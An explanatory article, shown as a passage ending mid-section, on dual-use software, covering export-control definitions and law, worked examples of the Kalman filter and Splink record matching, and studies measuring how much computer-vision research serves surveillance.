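# Dual-use software: why commercial, military and surveillance uses are hard to separate

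## What dual use means and how software came under export control

Dual-use software is software that can be used for both civilian and military purposes. Many writers now also apply the term to software with both legitimate and illegitimate uses, such as spyware that a police force might buy. Governments restrict some of this software through export controls, which are laws that require an official licence before certain goods, software or knowledge go to foreign places or persons. Software companies add their own restrictions in their terms of sale. Deciding which programs to restrict, and for whom, is difficult because a single program often has customers with very different purposes.

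The Team Awareness Kit (TAK), a map application owned by the US government, is one such program. It shows members of a group where the others are and lets them exchange messages, plan routes and share images. According to the TAK Product Center, the government office that maintains it, TAK began as a response to a formal request from US Special Operations Command, and its military functions include tools for parachute jumps and for requesting air strikes. Police forces adopted it later. The Milwaukee department used it for one night during a period of unrest and wanted more devices for the days that followed. Commercial firms use TAK to track assets, verify deliveries and guard concerts, and wildland firefighters use it in place of paper maps. The TAK Product Center's *2026 TAK Offsite Media Fact Sheet* reports more than 100,000 active users on the center's website.

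The code of the Team Awareness Kit (TAK) only partly separates military from civilian use. The TAK Product Center publishes civilian, government and military editions, and US Special Operations Command (SOCOM, 2021) reserves the military one for the US armed forces. The civilian edition is a free download, and its source code is public in the center's *AndroidTacticalAssaultKit-CIV* repository. A Colorado agency, the Center of Excellence for Advanced Technology Aerial Firefighting, calls this edition "demilitarized" in *Introduction to the Team Awareness Kit*. The word suits the functions that only soldiers want, such as the tools for air strikes, but it describes the common core less well. A live map with messaging is as useful to a platoon as to a fire crew, and the TAK Product Center describes the program as "operationally agnostic".

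Programs also travel the other way, from civilian to military hands. Ukrainian drone makers now widely use Betaflight, open-source flight-control software for multi-rotor aircraft, to build kamikaze drones, as Righetti and Boulanin (2026) report in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*

### The competing definitions

The most common definition in export control distinguishes civil use from military use. Righetti and Boulanin trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, a former research body of Congress, in the 1990s. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, likewise found no use of the term earlier than a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction, which left it undefined, as if readers already knew it. The European Union's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation keeps the distinction between civil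 and military use and, according to the law firm Kaufhold & Réveillaud, expressly includes software and technology.

Nuclear agreements distinguish between peaceful and non-peaceful uses, which does not always match the distinction between civilian and military uses. A reactor that powers a navy submarine is military, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid it because the treaty's ban applies to nuclear explosives.

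A third usage contrasts legitimate purposes with illegitimate ones, or benign with malign. Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* traces it to the years after 2001 and to an Australian laboratory whose researchers had accidentally made a mousepox virus with 100% lethality. A pox virus that lethal has obvious malign uses, but its military uses are doubtful because an army could hardly control it after release.

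The definition of dual use affects which uses of software a control would stop. A control that covers only military use would stop an army unit from using TAK to find flood victims, even though the purpose is peaceful. It would allow a police unit to use TAK to round up lawful demonstrators in peacetime, because the police are civil users, even though the purpose is illegitimate.

That gap explains much of the European argument over spyware. In *Unmasking the Term 'Dual Use' in EU Spyware Export Control*, Riecke (2023) describes how a term that originally distinguished peaceful from non-peaceful uses, or civil from military ones, gradually came to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses. From early on, the term both marked a technology as risky and justified trade in it, because a company may sell an item that has a second, acceptable use. Riecke argues that the label tilts EU debate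 towards state security and commercial interests and away from human rights, even though the EU rewrote its regulation in 2021 partly to control surveillance exports. A post on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, *Rethinking How We Talk about Spyware Regulation*, illustrates the point with Pegasus, the phone spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group. Most of the reported targeting with Pegasus took place in peacetime, so the military half of the definition does not cover it. The wider definition covers it but presupposes that some uses of spyware are legitimate, which many critics of spyware dispute.

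All of these definitions share a weakness, because almost anything can have a bad use, even a pair of scissors. In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, the philosopher of science John Forge (2009) argued that a category open to every possible bad use would be too large for anyone to control. He wanted the definition to depend on circumstances such as threat and risk. A threat exists when some group intends the bad use and has some chance of carrying it out. Risk is the likelihood that somebody will use research or technology to design weapons. On this account, an item is dual use if its original purpose was not weapons and either the risk that it will help to design or produce a weapon is high enough or the threat that it will go into an improvised weapon is great enough.

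An item can therefore be dual use in one place and not in another. Fertilizer that can go into a car bomb might count as dual use in Northern Ireland but not in Iceland, and Forge remarks that scissors are dual use between the airport security check and the baggage hall. Forge also thought it pointless to classify things so common that nobody can regulate their supply. That is a good reason not to classify spreadsheets as dual use, even though every army uses them. Forge's distinction between fertilizer and knowledge is harder to apply to software. If one shipment of fertilizer gets through, later ones can still be stopped, but knowledge of how to make a weapon can't be taken back once it spreads. A program is ready to use, like fertilizer, but its copies can't be recalled once they are released.

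Forge's definition has drawn two objections. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2024), in *Dual-Use Information Technology*, object that it leaves out technology that does harm without being part of a weapon. This is a serious omission for software, with spyware the obvious example. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens object to the definition's assumption that civilian use is good and military use bad. They ask whether anyone would deny soldiers a quantum-based brain scanner that detects blast injuries. Forge counts all weapons innovation as bad, including defensive work by friendly states, and openly assumes this rather than arguing for it. Forge therefore treats military technology with a benign second use as "a kind of reverse dual use" and sets it aside. This would exclude TAK, which spread from commandos to firefighters.

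Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens suggest separating three senses of "dual use": a description of what a technology can do, a regulatory label, and a moral judgement. An item on an export control list is dual use in the regulatory sense. The exporter must ask permission to sell it, but the listing does not determine whether the sale is morally right.

### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

States listed dual-use goods long before they had a term for them. Evans (2009) traces these lists back several centuries in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford thesis based partly on interviews with the officials who write control lists. The 1909 declaration on the laws of naval war included a class of "conditional contraband", goods such as food and fuel that a warring state could seize only if they were bound for the enemy's forces or government.

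During the Cold War, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) controlled the flow of technology from the West to the Communist bloc. Its lists included computers by 1954, and by 1985 the computer entry also covered intangible technology, the know-how behind the machines.

Software became a separate concern for export control through encryption, which according to Riebe and colleagues was the first information technology that states regulated as dual use. After the Second World War, the customers for encryption were mostly military, and the United States restricted the trade. Civilian demand then grew, especially with the World Wide Web, and from 1992 the United States adjusted its thresholds and allowed exports of mass-market products. Attempts to control computers also led governments to control software. Evans recounts that, after years of negotiation, governments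 acknowledged that computers were militarily significant and that little could be done to prevent their transfer. They gave up most of the effective control on hardware and moved to controlling software. This is hard to understand as a way of gaining control, because a program crosses a border more easily than a machine does. Evans allows that some control-list entries may have more symbolic than practical value.

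By then CoCom no longer existed. Its successor, since 1996, is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees a Munitions List for weapons and a Dual-Use List for other items it wants to monitor. It kept much of CoCom's structure and procedure but names no enemy. Membership is voluntary and, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Trimming Pegasus' Wings* (2021) explains, each state makes its own licensing decisions. If one member refuses an export of a listed item, another may still approve it and need only notify the rest. The lists take legal effect through the members' own laws. The EU regulation makes them binding in European law. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the dual-use list through the Export Administration Regulations. In 2013 the members added controls related to intrusion software, a category that includes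 programs like Pegasus. The lists still did not cover artificial intelligence as such when Riebe and colleagues surveyed them in 2024.

### Software and technology in law

Each category of the Dual-Use List has one section for software and another for technology, and the two words have different legal meanings. Software is one or more programs fixed in some medium. Technology is the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and it can take the form of documents or personal help. For example, a compiled program that guides a missile is software, while its design notes and training from the engineer who wrote it are technology. Many technology entries cover only "required" information, meaning the part responsible for the product reaching the controlled level of performance.

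US law treats showing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), but it does not apply this rule to compiled programs. A company may therefore be able to give a foreign employee a compiled program but need a licence to show the same employee its source code or the technology behind it.

Machine learning fits poorly into the categories of software and technology. An algorithm written in words or equations is information, so it can only be technology until a programmer implements it as software. Training data are not a program either. They could count as technology if a developer needs them to build a controlled item, although the drafters of "technical data" were not thinking of anything like a million labelled photographs. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the hardest to classify. Like data, they do nothing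 until other code loads them, but they determine nearly everything the finished system does, as a program would. When BIS wrote a control on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, it classified them as technology. Four months later it announced that it would withdraw the rule, so the classification was barely tested.

### How a licence decision runs

An exporter normally starts by checking whether the item matches an entry on a control list. Many entries cover only software that is "specially designed" for a controlled purpose. The exporter then checks for exemptions, such as the one in EU law for software in the public domain. The next step is to consider the destination, since a listed item may need no licence for a close ally but need one for most other countries. Finally, the exporter considers the end user and the end use, because a catch-all control can require a licence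 even for unlisted software. If a licence is necessary, officials decide whether to grant it. The civilian edition of TAK for Android phones was classified at the first step as EAR99, the US label for items that fall under the export regulations but match no entry. It still may not go to an embargoed country, a party of concern or a prohibited end use, according to CivTAK's *Download* page. Only the check against the list examines the software itself, while the other steps depend on how the developer released it, where it is going and who wants it.

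### Evans's three assumptions

Evans argues that all export controls rest on the assumptions that a government can know who should be denied a technology, control its transfer, and define the items to be controlled.

CoCom could easily identify the adversary because it was created to restrict exports to the Communist bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no fixed adversary. Russia was a founding member, and most of the other members now restrict exports to Russia. A developer who puts a program on a public website knows even less about who will download it.

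The transfer is no easier to police. CivTAK, the user community for the civilian edition, uses a password to keep restricted downloaders off one of its file servers, but displays the password on the server's opening page. The official TAK website admits only visitors with US internet addresses, which anyone can get through a commercial VPN. Secrecy is a stronger barrier, but any insider can break it. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a dissatisfied NSO Group employee copied the source code of Pegasus and offered it for sale on the dark web.

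Evans concentrates on how the controlled item is defined, because earlier research had largely taken the definition for granted. He finds that officials have no theory for recognising a dual-use technology. They agree on wording where they can, considering the technology's military significance, whether a control is workable, and whether the text can be translated reliably into more than a dozen languages. "Today's dual-use technology may be tomorrow's mobile phone," Evans writes. For hardware, officials can at least use physical properties. One entry for infrared sensors, for instance, is based on their response to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. But if an army and a delivery firm run identical copies of a program, no measurement of the program can distinguish the military use from the commercial one.

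## Why the same code can serve opposite ends

Weapons and surveillance systems rely on software for general tasks that civilian organisations also need done, such as estimating a position, comparing two records or recognising an object in a picture. How much civilian and military systems can share depends on the type of software, and even where the core code is identical, the work around it often differs.

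### Guidance: the Kalman filter

Anything that navigates has to work out where it is from imperfect information. A phone in a moving car can predict its position from its last known position and speed, but small errors add up. It can also take a satellite fix, but each one is off by a few metres. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, combines a prediction with a measurement into an estimate more accurate than either.

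The method needs a figure for the uncertainty of each. It uses the variance, which is the average squared error, so a variance of 25 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 metres. Suppose that an object moves along a straight line. The prediction puts it at 100 metres, with a variance of 25, and a sensor puts it at 110 metres, with a variance of 75. The filter first computes the weight that the measurement should have, called the gain, and then corrects the estimate and its variance:

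gain = 25 / (25 + 75) = 0.25

new estimate = 100 + 0.25 × (110 − 100) = 102.5 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.25) × 25 = 18.75

The estimate moves a quarter of the way towards the measurement because the measurement has three times the variance of the prediction. The new variance is lower than either original variance because the filter uses both sources of information.

The filter then predicts where the object will be at the next measurement. If the object covers about 20 metres in that time, the next prediction is 122.5 metres. The object's motion is never perfectly regular, so the variance has to grow again. If this irregularity adds 6.25, the variance returns to 25 and the cycle repeats with the same gain.

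These sums are the same whether the object is a phone, an airliner or a missile. Levy's *The Kalman Filter* explains the method using the example of estimating an electrical resistor's resistance, although Levy's own work included a method for evaluating the accuracy of the Trident II missile. Real navigation systems track many quantities at once, including speed and orientation, so they use matrices where the example uses single numbers. They often combine satellite positions, which are noisy but hardly drift, with motion sensor readings, which are smooth but drift.

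The purpose does affect the filter's settings. An engineer has to choose figures for sensor noise and the irregularity of the motion, and Levy warns that a wrong figure for the motion can dramatically affect performance. Settings for a pedestrian would work badly for an aircraft. But an engineer can change the settings, and an airliner and a military transport that fly in similar ways need similar ones. The filter also only produces estimates, while other software chooses the destination and moves the controls.

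Military money paid for some of the early research. According to Rice (2007), in *Computer Mouse, Kalman Filter Trace Origins to Air Force Basic Research Funding*, the US Air Force's research office began supporting Kalman in 1954 because fast jets had to combine imprecise data from many sensors. Stanley Schmidt, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, needed a way to navigate to the Moon and soon invited Kalman to lecture. According to NASA, Kalman's method was for linear problems, so Schmidt extended it to handle the nonlinear problem of flying to the Moon. The computer on Apollo 11 had less than a megabyte of memory, but Aerospace America's *Rudolf Kalman's work became a mainstay in flight-control software* explains that this was enough because the filter needs only its latest estimate, not the whole history of measurements.

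Accounts differ on who used the Kalman filter first. *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace and Industry* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) places the first publicly known application at NASA Ames in the early 1960s. *Global Positioning Systems, Inertial Navigation, and Integration* (Grewal, Weill and Andrews, 2007) places the first practical implementation on the C-5A, a military transport aircraft. Both may be right, since NASA's early work was for a feasibility study and the C-5A carried the filter in flight. Either way, civil and military engineers adopted it within the same decade.

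The Kalman filter's uses have multiplied since. Rice lists missiles, submarines and the autopilots of both commercial and military aircraft. The US aviation regulator added a version to its aircraft-tracking systems. Aerospace America mentions weather forecasts and the location of mobile phones, the National Academy of Engineering (2008) adds automated drug delivery, and Levy refers to work on the demographics of the French beef cattle herd. Kalman filtering is also the typical way to combine satellite and motion data for pedestrians with a phone, according to *Accurate Pedestrian Tracking in Urban Canyons* (2026), which tests an alternative. The theory was never an American secret. In *Kalman Filtering*, Stepanov (2011), who wrote from a navigation institute in St Petersburg, describes Kalman's contacts with Russian scientists and their own contributions to filtering.

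### Data processing: matching records about one person

Tax offices, banks, hospitals and armies keep records on people, and they often need to know which records refer to the same person. This is difficult when the records share no identification number and contain misspelt names or old addresses. Splink, a free program from the UK Ministry of Justice, estimates the probability that two records match. The ministry built it to link data from courts, prisons and probation, because the existing free packages could not handle tens or hundreds of millions of records.

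For each item in a record, the program compares two probabilities: how often the item would agree if the records belonged to one person, and how often it would agree by chance if they belonged to two. In the example figures in the Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, two records of one person have the same date of birth 98% of the time, while two strangers share one about once in 10,000 cases. A shared date of birth is therefore 9,800 times as likely if the records match. The program converts this ratio to a base-2 logarithm, about 13.3, so that it can add the evidence from different items instead of multiplying it. The ministry's worked example compares two records that agree on some items and not on others:

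| Evidence | Match weight | Effect on the odds of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Before any comparison | −6.67 | about 1 to 100 |
| Forename | +4.74 | multiplies them by 27 |
| Surname | +6.49 | multiplies them by 90 |
| Date of birth | −1.97 | divides them by 4 |
| City | −1.12 | divides them by 2 |
| Email address | +8.00 | multiplies them by 256 |
| Total | about +9.5 | about 700 to 1 |

Odds of 700 to 1 equal a probability of about 0.999, even though the date of birth and the city count against a match. The addition is valid only if the items are independent. A city and a postcode, for instance, are nearly the same piece of evidence, so counting both would exaggerate the result.

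Splink does the same calculation whatever the user wants to do with the match. The Ministry of Justice's *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage* lists known users. Lewisham Council in London found more than 500 additional families who were entitled to free school meals and enrolled them automatically. The Ministry of Defence checks applicants for a veterans' card against historic records. The UK competition authority has used Splink to work out who controls which companies. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes a pilot in Essex in which Splink finds the police reference numbers of people on probation. The probation service sends those numbers to the police every day to check for new arrests.

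The user's purpose affects how high the probability must be before the program treats two records as one person. One reasonable rule is to accept a match only if the odds in its favour exceed the harm of a false match divided by the harm of a missed one. If a council regards both mistakes as equally bad, any odds better than even are enough. If a false match would be a thousand times worse than a missed one, because police would arrest or soldiers would shoot the wrong person, the pair in the table fails at 700 to 1.

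At least one commercial product has moved from casinos to intelligence work and on to banking. The Las Vegas company Systems Research & Development sold casinos a program called NORA ("Non-Obvious Relationship Awareness"), which merged records from many computer systems, searched them for hidden connections between people and sent an alert when a connection fitted a preset rule. In-Q-Tel (2002), an investment firm that the CIA funds, invested in the company because it saw a use for the program in intelligence. The company's chief executive called national security "the ultimate application of asset protection". IBM bought the company in 2005 and, according to NASA, later used the same class of technology to detect fraud for a financial services firm. *NORA and ANNA* (Barrett, 2004) reported that the program could follow connections across more than 30 degrees of separation. A chain that long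 could probably link almost any two people, so the program's alerts depended heavily on which connections the customer treated as suspicious.

Armed forces match identities on a large scale. The US Department of Defense's *Identity Activities* (2016) is a guidance note on telling one person or persona from another to support military decisions. The data include credit scores, criminal records and travel patterns as well as fingerprints, according to MeriTalk's *The Situation Report*. US Special Operations Command shares identity information with intelligence agencies and uses the results in its targeting cycle, according to TWZ's *"Identity Intel Ops" Turn US Special Operators Into Combat Detectives*. The software may well differ from a welfare office's, but both are used for the same task, deciding whether two records concern one person.

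The different uses also share typical mistakes. The two main risks the Ministry of Justice names in using Splink are wrong links and lower accuracy for groups whose records have more typing errors or gaps. In military use, a wrong link can be hard to notice later. Biometric Update's *The US counter-cartel fight is becoming an identity intelligence war* (2026) warns that weak data can look like corroborated intelligence once analysts have merged it into a target package.

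### Machine learning: adapting a trained model

Kalman filters follow rules that a person wrote. A machine-learning model gets most of its behaviour from training, which adjusts its weights little by little until its outputs come close to the right answers in a set of examples. Fine-tuning starts with an existing model's weights instead of random numbers and adjusts them using new examples.

A toy model with a single weight shows how training adjusts a model to new data. The model multiplies its input by the weight, which is 2, so an input of 1 gives an output of 2. Suppose the right answer in the new data is 3. The training program calculates how the squared error would change if the weight changed, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from 2 to 2.2, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Real models have millions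 or billions of weights, but the training program corrects them in the same way whether the examples are invoices or intercepted messages.

Fine-tuning saves work because much of the earlier training remains useful. A model that finds cattle in aerial photographs already responds to outlines and shadows seen from above. A developer can keep most of its weights, replace the last part, which assigns the labels, and train it to find stranded flood victims or military vehicles. For very large models, developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on. One layer might have nearly 17 million weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 grid. An add-on made of two 4,096 by 8 grids has about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. General language models may need no new training, since a user can instruct the same model to summarise customer complaints or intelligence reports.

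The underlying algorithms are even more general. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that most would not count as "required" technology under export law, even when that law controls the finished model.

### What military use still requires

Civilian and military systems are still not interchangeable. To detect new objects, a model needs labelled pictures of them in the conditions where it will be used, and an army may have few pictures of an opponent's equipment. Brockmann reports that many arms producers collect and label their own training data or commission a private data set, which can also reveal a model's purpose. The sensors may also differ. A model trained on daylight colour photographs can fail with a thermal camera at night because the same object produces a different image.

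The developer then has to connect the model to other equipment, perhaps on a small computer with no network connection. Navigation engineers face a similar problem. Levy describes filters that track only a few quantities so that they fit on a small computer, and engineers need special methods to check how such a filter will perform. The organisation that uses the system also has to write procedures and train its staff, which takes effort even in an office. The Ministry of Justice (2026) says that running Splink once is usually straightforward, but running it every week on several data sets, with results that staff can audit and recover, is harder.

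Military tests must also allow for opponents who hide, jam signals or plant false information, which a delivery company may never have to consider. High stakes make testing stricter in civilian projects too. *Applications of Kalman Filtering in Aerospace 1960 to the Present* (Grewal and Andrews, 2010) reports that engineers had to show the Kalman filter was reliable before Apollo could use it, because astronauts' lives depended on it.

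How much the work of adapting software to a new use hinders a user depends on the user's standards. An air force that wants a certified system may spend far more on data and testing than on the original code. An armed group that accepts frequent failures, or does not care whom it hits, can skip much of that work. The work slows a conversion, but much of it is ordinary engineering, so outsiders cannot easily tell that a conversion is under way.

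### How software differs from uranium and machine tools

Uranium and machine tools also have civilian and military uses, but their physical properties help governments control them. A supplier who hands over a kilogram of uranium no longer has it, and inspectors can weigh what is left and measure its enrichment. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5% U-235, far below what bomb makers want, so the measurement gives some idea of how close a stock is to military use. A machine tool is heavy and expensive, and a buyer who wants a second one has to find someone to build it.

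Anyone who has a program can copy it at almost no cost and keep the original. Splink had been downloaded more than three million times by August 2022 (Linacre 2022, *Splink*), and its makers say they do not hear from most users. The number of users is surely much smaller, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but nobody could trace where all the copies went. Brockmann notes that transfers of AI models and training data are almost always intangible, which makes them much harder for authorities to see than a shipment. To prove a violation, authorities may need a specialised audit with digital forensics.

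Programs are also easy to change. A Splink user can change the matching threshold by editing one number, while a machine tool may need new hardware to make a different class of part. A programmer who has the source code can remove a restriction or add a function. Compiled programs are harder to alter, and a company that keeps its software on its own servers can prevent others from copying or modifying it. Skill also limits what people can do with a copy. Levy warns that rounding errors in a Kalman filter can have disastrous effects, and an untrained user might not recognise the cause.

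What a program does depends on its data and the systems around it, which is much less true of enriched uranium. Splink, a program for linking records, finds children who should get free meals when it is given a list of families and their benefits. It also helps the police find arrests when it is given a list of people on probation. Neither use requires special equipment that might attract attention, because an ordinary laptop can link a million records with Splink in about a minute.

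### Whether software is neutral

The same software can have many uses, but people disagree about whether its designer shares responsibility for the uses that become common. Some see software as neutral, a means that people can use well or badly. Critics of this view argue that design makes some uses easier, cheaper or more tempting than others. For example, a park bench with an armrest in the middle lets anyone sit but prevents homeless people from lying down.

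In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) sides with the critics. The study examines drone swarms for disaster response and comes from a Dutch project that develops such swarms for both soldiers and rescuers. The people who direct a swarm see information that software has already filtered, scored and ranked. If being visible to the sensors comes to mean being eligible for rescue, people whose needs are hard to measure will lose out. Choices about how the software sorts information can become part of standard procedures and training. Longo calls dual use "a design question" and wants developers to deliberately build limits into systems from the start.

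The Kalman filter is the hardest of the three examples for the critics. It minimises the average squared error, a choice that treats equal errors to the left and right as equally bad, which might not suit a ship with rocks on one side. But this choice favours neither soldiers nor civilians, and Levy adds that many other reasonable criteria would produce the same estimate. Air Force funding influenced which problems Kalman worked on, but it did not tie the solution to military use. A finished navigation system is less neutral, since its engineers have chosen sensors and settings for a particular kind of vehicle.

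Record matching gives the critics a stronger case. Splink "makes no assumptions about the type of entity being linked" (Real World Data Science, 2023), so it can match companies or court cases as well as people. But its capacity to link 100 million records is most valuable to organisations that hold that many, mainly governments and large companies. The people in the records seldom gain a comparable power over those organisations. The form of the output also matters. The Ministry of Justice produces a weekly table of links for its researchers, without names or other personal identifiers, while the Essex pilot produces the police numbers of particular people. Both systems use the same matching program, but the researchers' table suits statistics and is of little direct use for finding anyone, whereas the pilot exists to keep track of individuals.

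How far a machine learning model favours one use depends largely on how specialised it is. A general image model is not obviously suited to one customer over another. A detector that sorts people into "threat" and "no threat" contains somebody's judgement about what a threat looks like, and its operator may mistake that judgement for an observation. General language models can also change which tasks are practical without favouring any of them. Reading millions of private messages used to require many people, and the expense of hiring them limited surveillance even where the law did not. A model that makes reading cheap helps a company process its invoices, but it may matter more to a security service that could never have hired enough readers.

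The claim of neutrality is therefore most convincing for formulas and general components, and weakest for finished systems. Longo's remedy is also easier to apply to a finished system, where a developer can leave names out of the output or require a second person's approval. A developer who runs the system for its users can keep such limits in place, but users who receive the source code can remove them.

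## Measuring the overlap between civilian and surveillance software

Two examples, the Kalman filter and Splink, aren't enough to establish how much software civilian and surveillance users share overall. Researchers have tried to measure the overlap in computer vision, which is software that interprets images and video. One team found that 90% of the papers it read involved extracting data about people, while another put surveillance research at about 6% of the field. The figures differ largely because the teams defined surveillance differently. A third team studied companies instead of papers and estimated how far access to police data helped Chinese firms make commercial products.

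### Research that extracts data about people

For *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers published from 1990 to 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's most influential conference. They also collected more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers. *Nature* published the final version in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*.

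The team defined surveillance as gathering, extracting or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. The team argues that the possibility of monitoring can itself make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves, so a technology that makes monitoring possible counts even if nobody uses it to spy.

Six researchers read 100 papers from 2010 to 2020 and 100 patents that cite them, line by line and including the figures, and recorded the most specific kind of human data in each document. Of the papers, 35 dealt with body parts (mostly faces), 36 with whole bodies, 18 with spaces such as homes, offices and streets, and one with other personal traces. Nine did not specify their data, and only one was limited to non-human data. The patents were similar. In the published study, 90% of papers and 86% of patents dealt with human data, according to Nature Asia's press release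 (2025). In the preprint, 68% of the 200 documents dealt with bodies or body parts.

With a sample of 100 papers, chance alone would rarely move a figure of 90% by more than about six points. The definition used to count papers matters much more. One paper on splitting a scene into separate objects counted because its example picture showed the inside of an office. Software that helps a self-driving car avoid pedestrians also counts. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, defended counting it in 404 Media's *How the "Surveillance AI Pipeline" Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, on the grounds that such cars film people without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. That is a good reason to worry about the recordings, but the same detection software could run in a car that deleted every image immediately.

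Reading whole documents revealed details that a quick search would miss. Computer-vision researchers often use the word "object" for both people and things. One paper described its subject as object classification and never mentioned humans, but tiny print in its first figure listed "person", "people" and "person sitting" among the classes. The team calls this obfuscation. It may often be habit, since one algorithm can find both people and chairs, but either way a reader cannot rely on the title to learn whether the software works on people.

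### Research that surveillance patents cite

To follow the trend over time across thousands of patents, Kalluri and colleagues searched them for 57 words and phrases, including "surveillance", "prison" and "military" but also "face", "hand", "office", "street" and "recommend". They classified a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of these terms, and counted a paper as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it.

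On this measure, which counts only papers that patents cite, the share rose from 50% of 664 papers in the 1990s to 79% of 2,327 papers in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents grew from about 330 to about 1,840, the fivefold rise that *Nature* published. Most of that growth came from the total number of papers cited by patents, which grew by a factor of 3.5, while the share grew by a factor of about 1.6.

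The 79% is weaker evidence than the hand count. The team checked ten random patents for each word and dropped ambiguous words such as "store", which often refers to computer memory, but kept "hand", which also occurs in "on the other hand". Counting a paper when just one citing patent contains a listed word raises the figure further. About half of the patents, some 11,000 of 23,000, contained a listed word. If matches fell at random, a paper with one citing patent would have a 50% chance of counting, and a paper with three would have a chance of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A paper cited by many patents is therefore likely to count whatever its subject.

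A citation also doesn't prove that an inventor used the research. Patents cite papers to describe earlier methods, and many patented inventions never become products. Other errors make the count too low. The citation data captured only about 78% of the links between papers and patents, and a security agency may never patent its software.

The shift towards people is probably real all the same, because the papers' titles also changed, and this evidence does not depend on the list of 57 words. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of titles in the 1990s, while "action", "person" and "semantic" were typical in the 2010s.

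The team also asked whether a few institutions were responsible. Among institutions with at least ten papers that patents cite, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83% of countries and 69% of subfields, including some with no obvious connection to people, such as computer graphics. Trinity College Dublin, where the co-author Abeba Birhane works, names Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the largest sources. Birhane concludes that surveillance is "pervasive and normalised" in the field, and the sociologist Jathan Sadowski agreed in a commentary that *Nature* published with the article. But the keyword list may be too broad, since it classes most of computer graphics as surveillance research.

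### Research on six surveillance tasks

The much lower figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, analysed about 260,000 English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and picked out the tasks that the paper addressed. The researchers then counted papers on six tasks that could help a state watch its population:

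- recognising faces
- recognising the same person in different camera views (person re-identification)
- recognising actions
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool face recognition

A search using 39 terms for these tasks found about 14,000 papers, or 5.5% of the total. The share hardly changed over the five years. In 2019 it was 4% in the United States and the European Union, 6% in China, and between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China published more surveillance research than any other country mainly because it published more computer-vision research of every kind.

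Acharya and colleagues excluded tasks with many other applications, such as removing noise from images, which improves wedding photographs as well as surveillance footage. They also excluded vehicle tracking, although a car's movements can reveal its driver's. They left out general terms such as "video surveillance" because these name no particular research problem, but including them would still have left the share below 7%.

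Even this narrow list includes some harmless work. "Face detection" is one of the 39 terms, but a camera can use it just to focus, and shops count crowds to measure foot traffic. The study also could not cover classified research, unpublished company work or papers in Chinese.

### Why the two counts differ

| Study | What counts as surveillance research | Papers in the total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
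| Kalluri and colleagues, hand count | Extracts any data about people, including the spaces they use | 100 conference papers that patents cite | 90% |
| Same, bodies only | Extracts data about bodies or body parts | The same 100 papers | 71% |
| Same, keyword count | At least one citing patent contains one of 57 words | Conference papers of the 2010s that patents cite | 79% |
| Acharya and colleagues | Title or abstract names one of six tasks | About 260,000 papers, 2015 to 2019 | 5.5% |

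Both studies count papers on face recognition. The first also counts papers on pedestrian detection for cars, but "pedestrian detection" is not among CSET's 39 terms. A paper on a method for labelling office furniture can count in the first study but not in the second.

General-purpose research explains much of the difference. In 2019 roughly half of all computer-vision papers dealt with general tasks such as detecting objects. If CSET had counted all of them as surveillance research, its share would have risen to about 55% at most. The rest of the gap may exist because Kalluri and colleagues read full texts and pictures, counted human data in papers on other applications, and sampled only papers already linked to patents. Their sample also came from one leading conference, which may differ from the field as a whole.

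The narrow count is better for finding research that is specifically about watching people, but it misses much of what makes surveillance software work. Acharya and colleagues give the example of the most cited 2019 paper on person re-identification in their data, which described a system that followed shoppers through six cameras in a supermarket. Most of the system's improvement came from general techniques for training neural networks, and a smaller part came from methods designed for recognising people. A government that restricted research on the six tasks would not have restricted those general techniques, but restricting everything in the 90% would have covered most of computer vision, including the software that stops cars from hitting pedestrians.

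### From police data to commercial products

Counts of papers can show what software might do, but not whether a company actually reuses its surveillance work. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested for such reuse among Chinese facial-recognition firms. These firms need huge numbers of faces to train their software, and the Chinese police have them. One contract in Heilongjiang Province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

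The economists identified 7,837 firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They looked at each firm's first contract with the police or another public security agency. They could not see what data a firm received, so they estimated it from the number of surveillance cameras. They called a contract "data-rich" if, when the agency awarded it, the local area had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" if the area had fewer. Cameras per resident matter because software learns more from repeated views of the same face.

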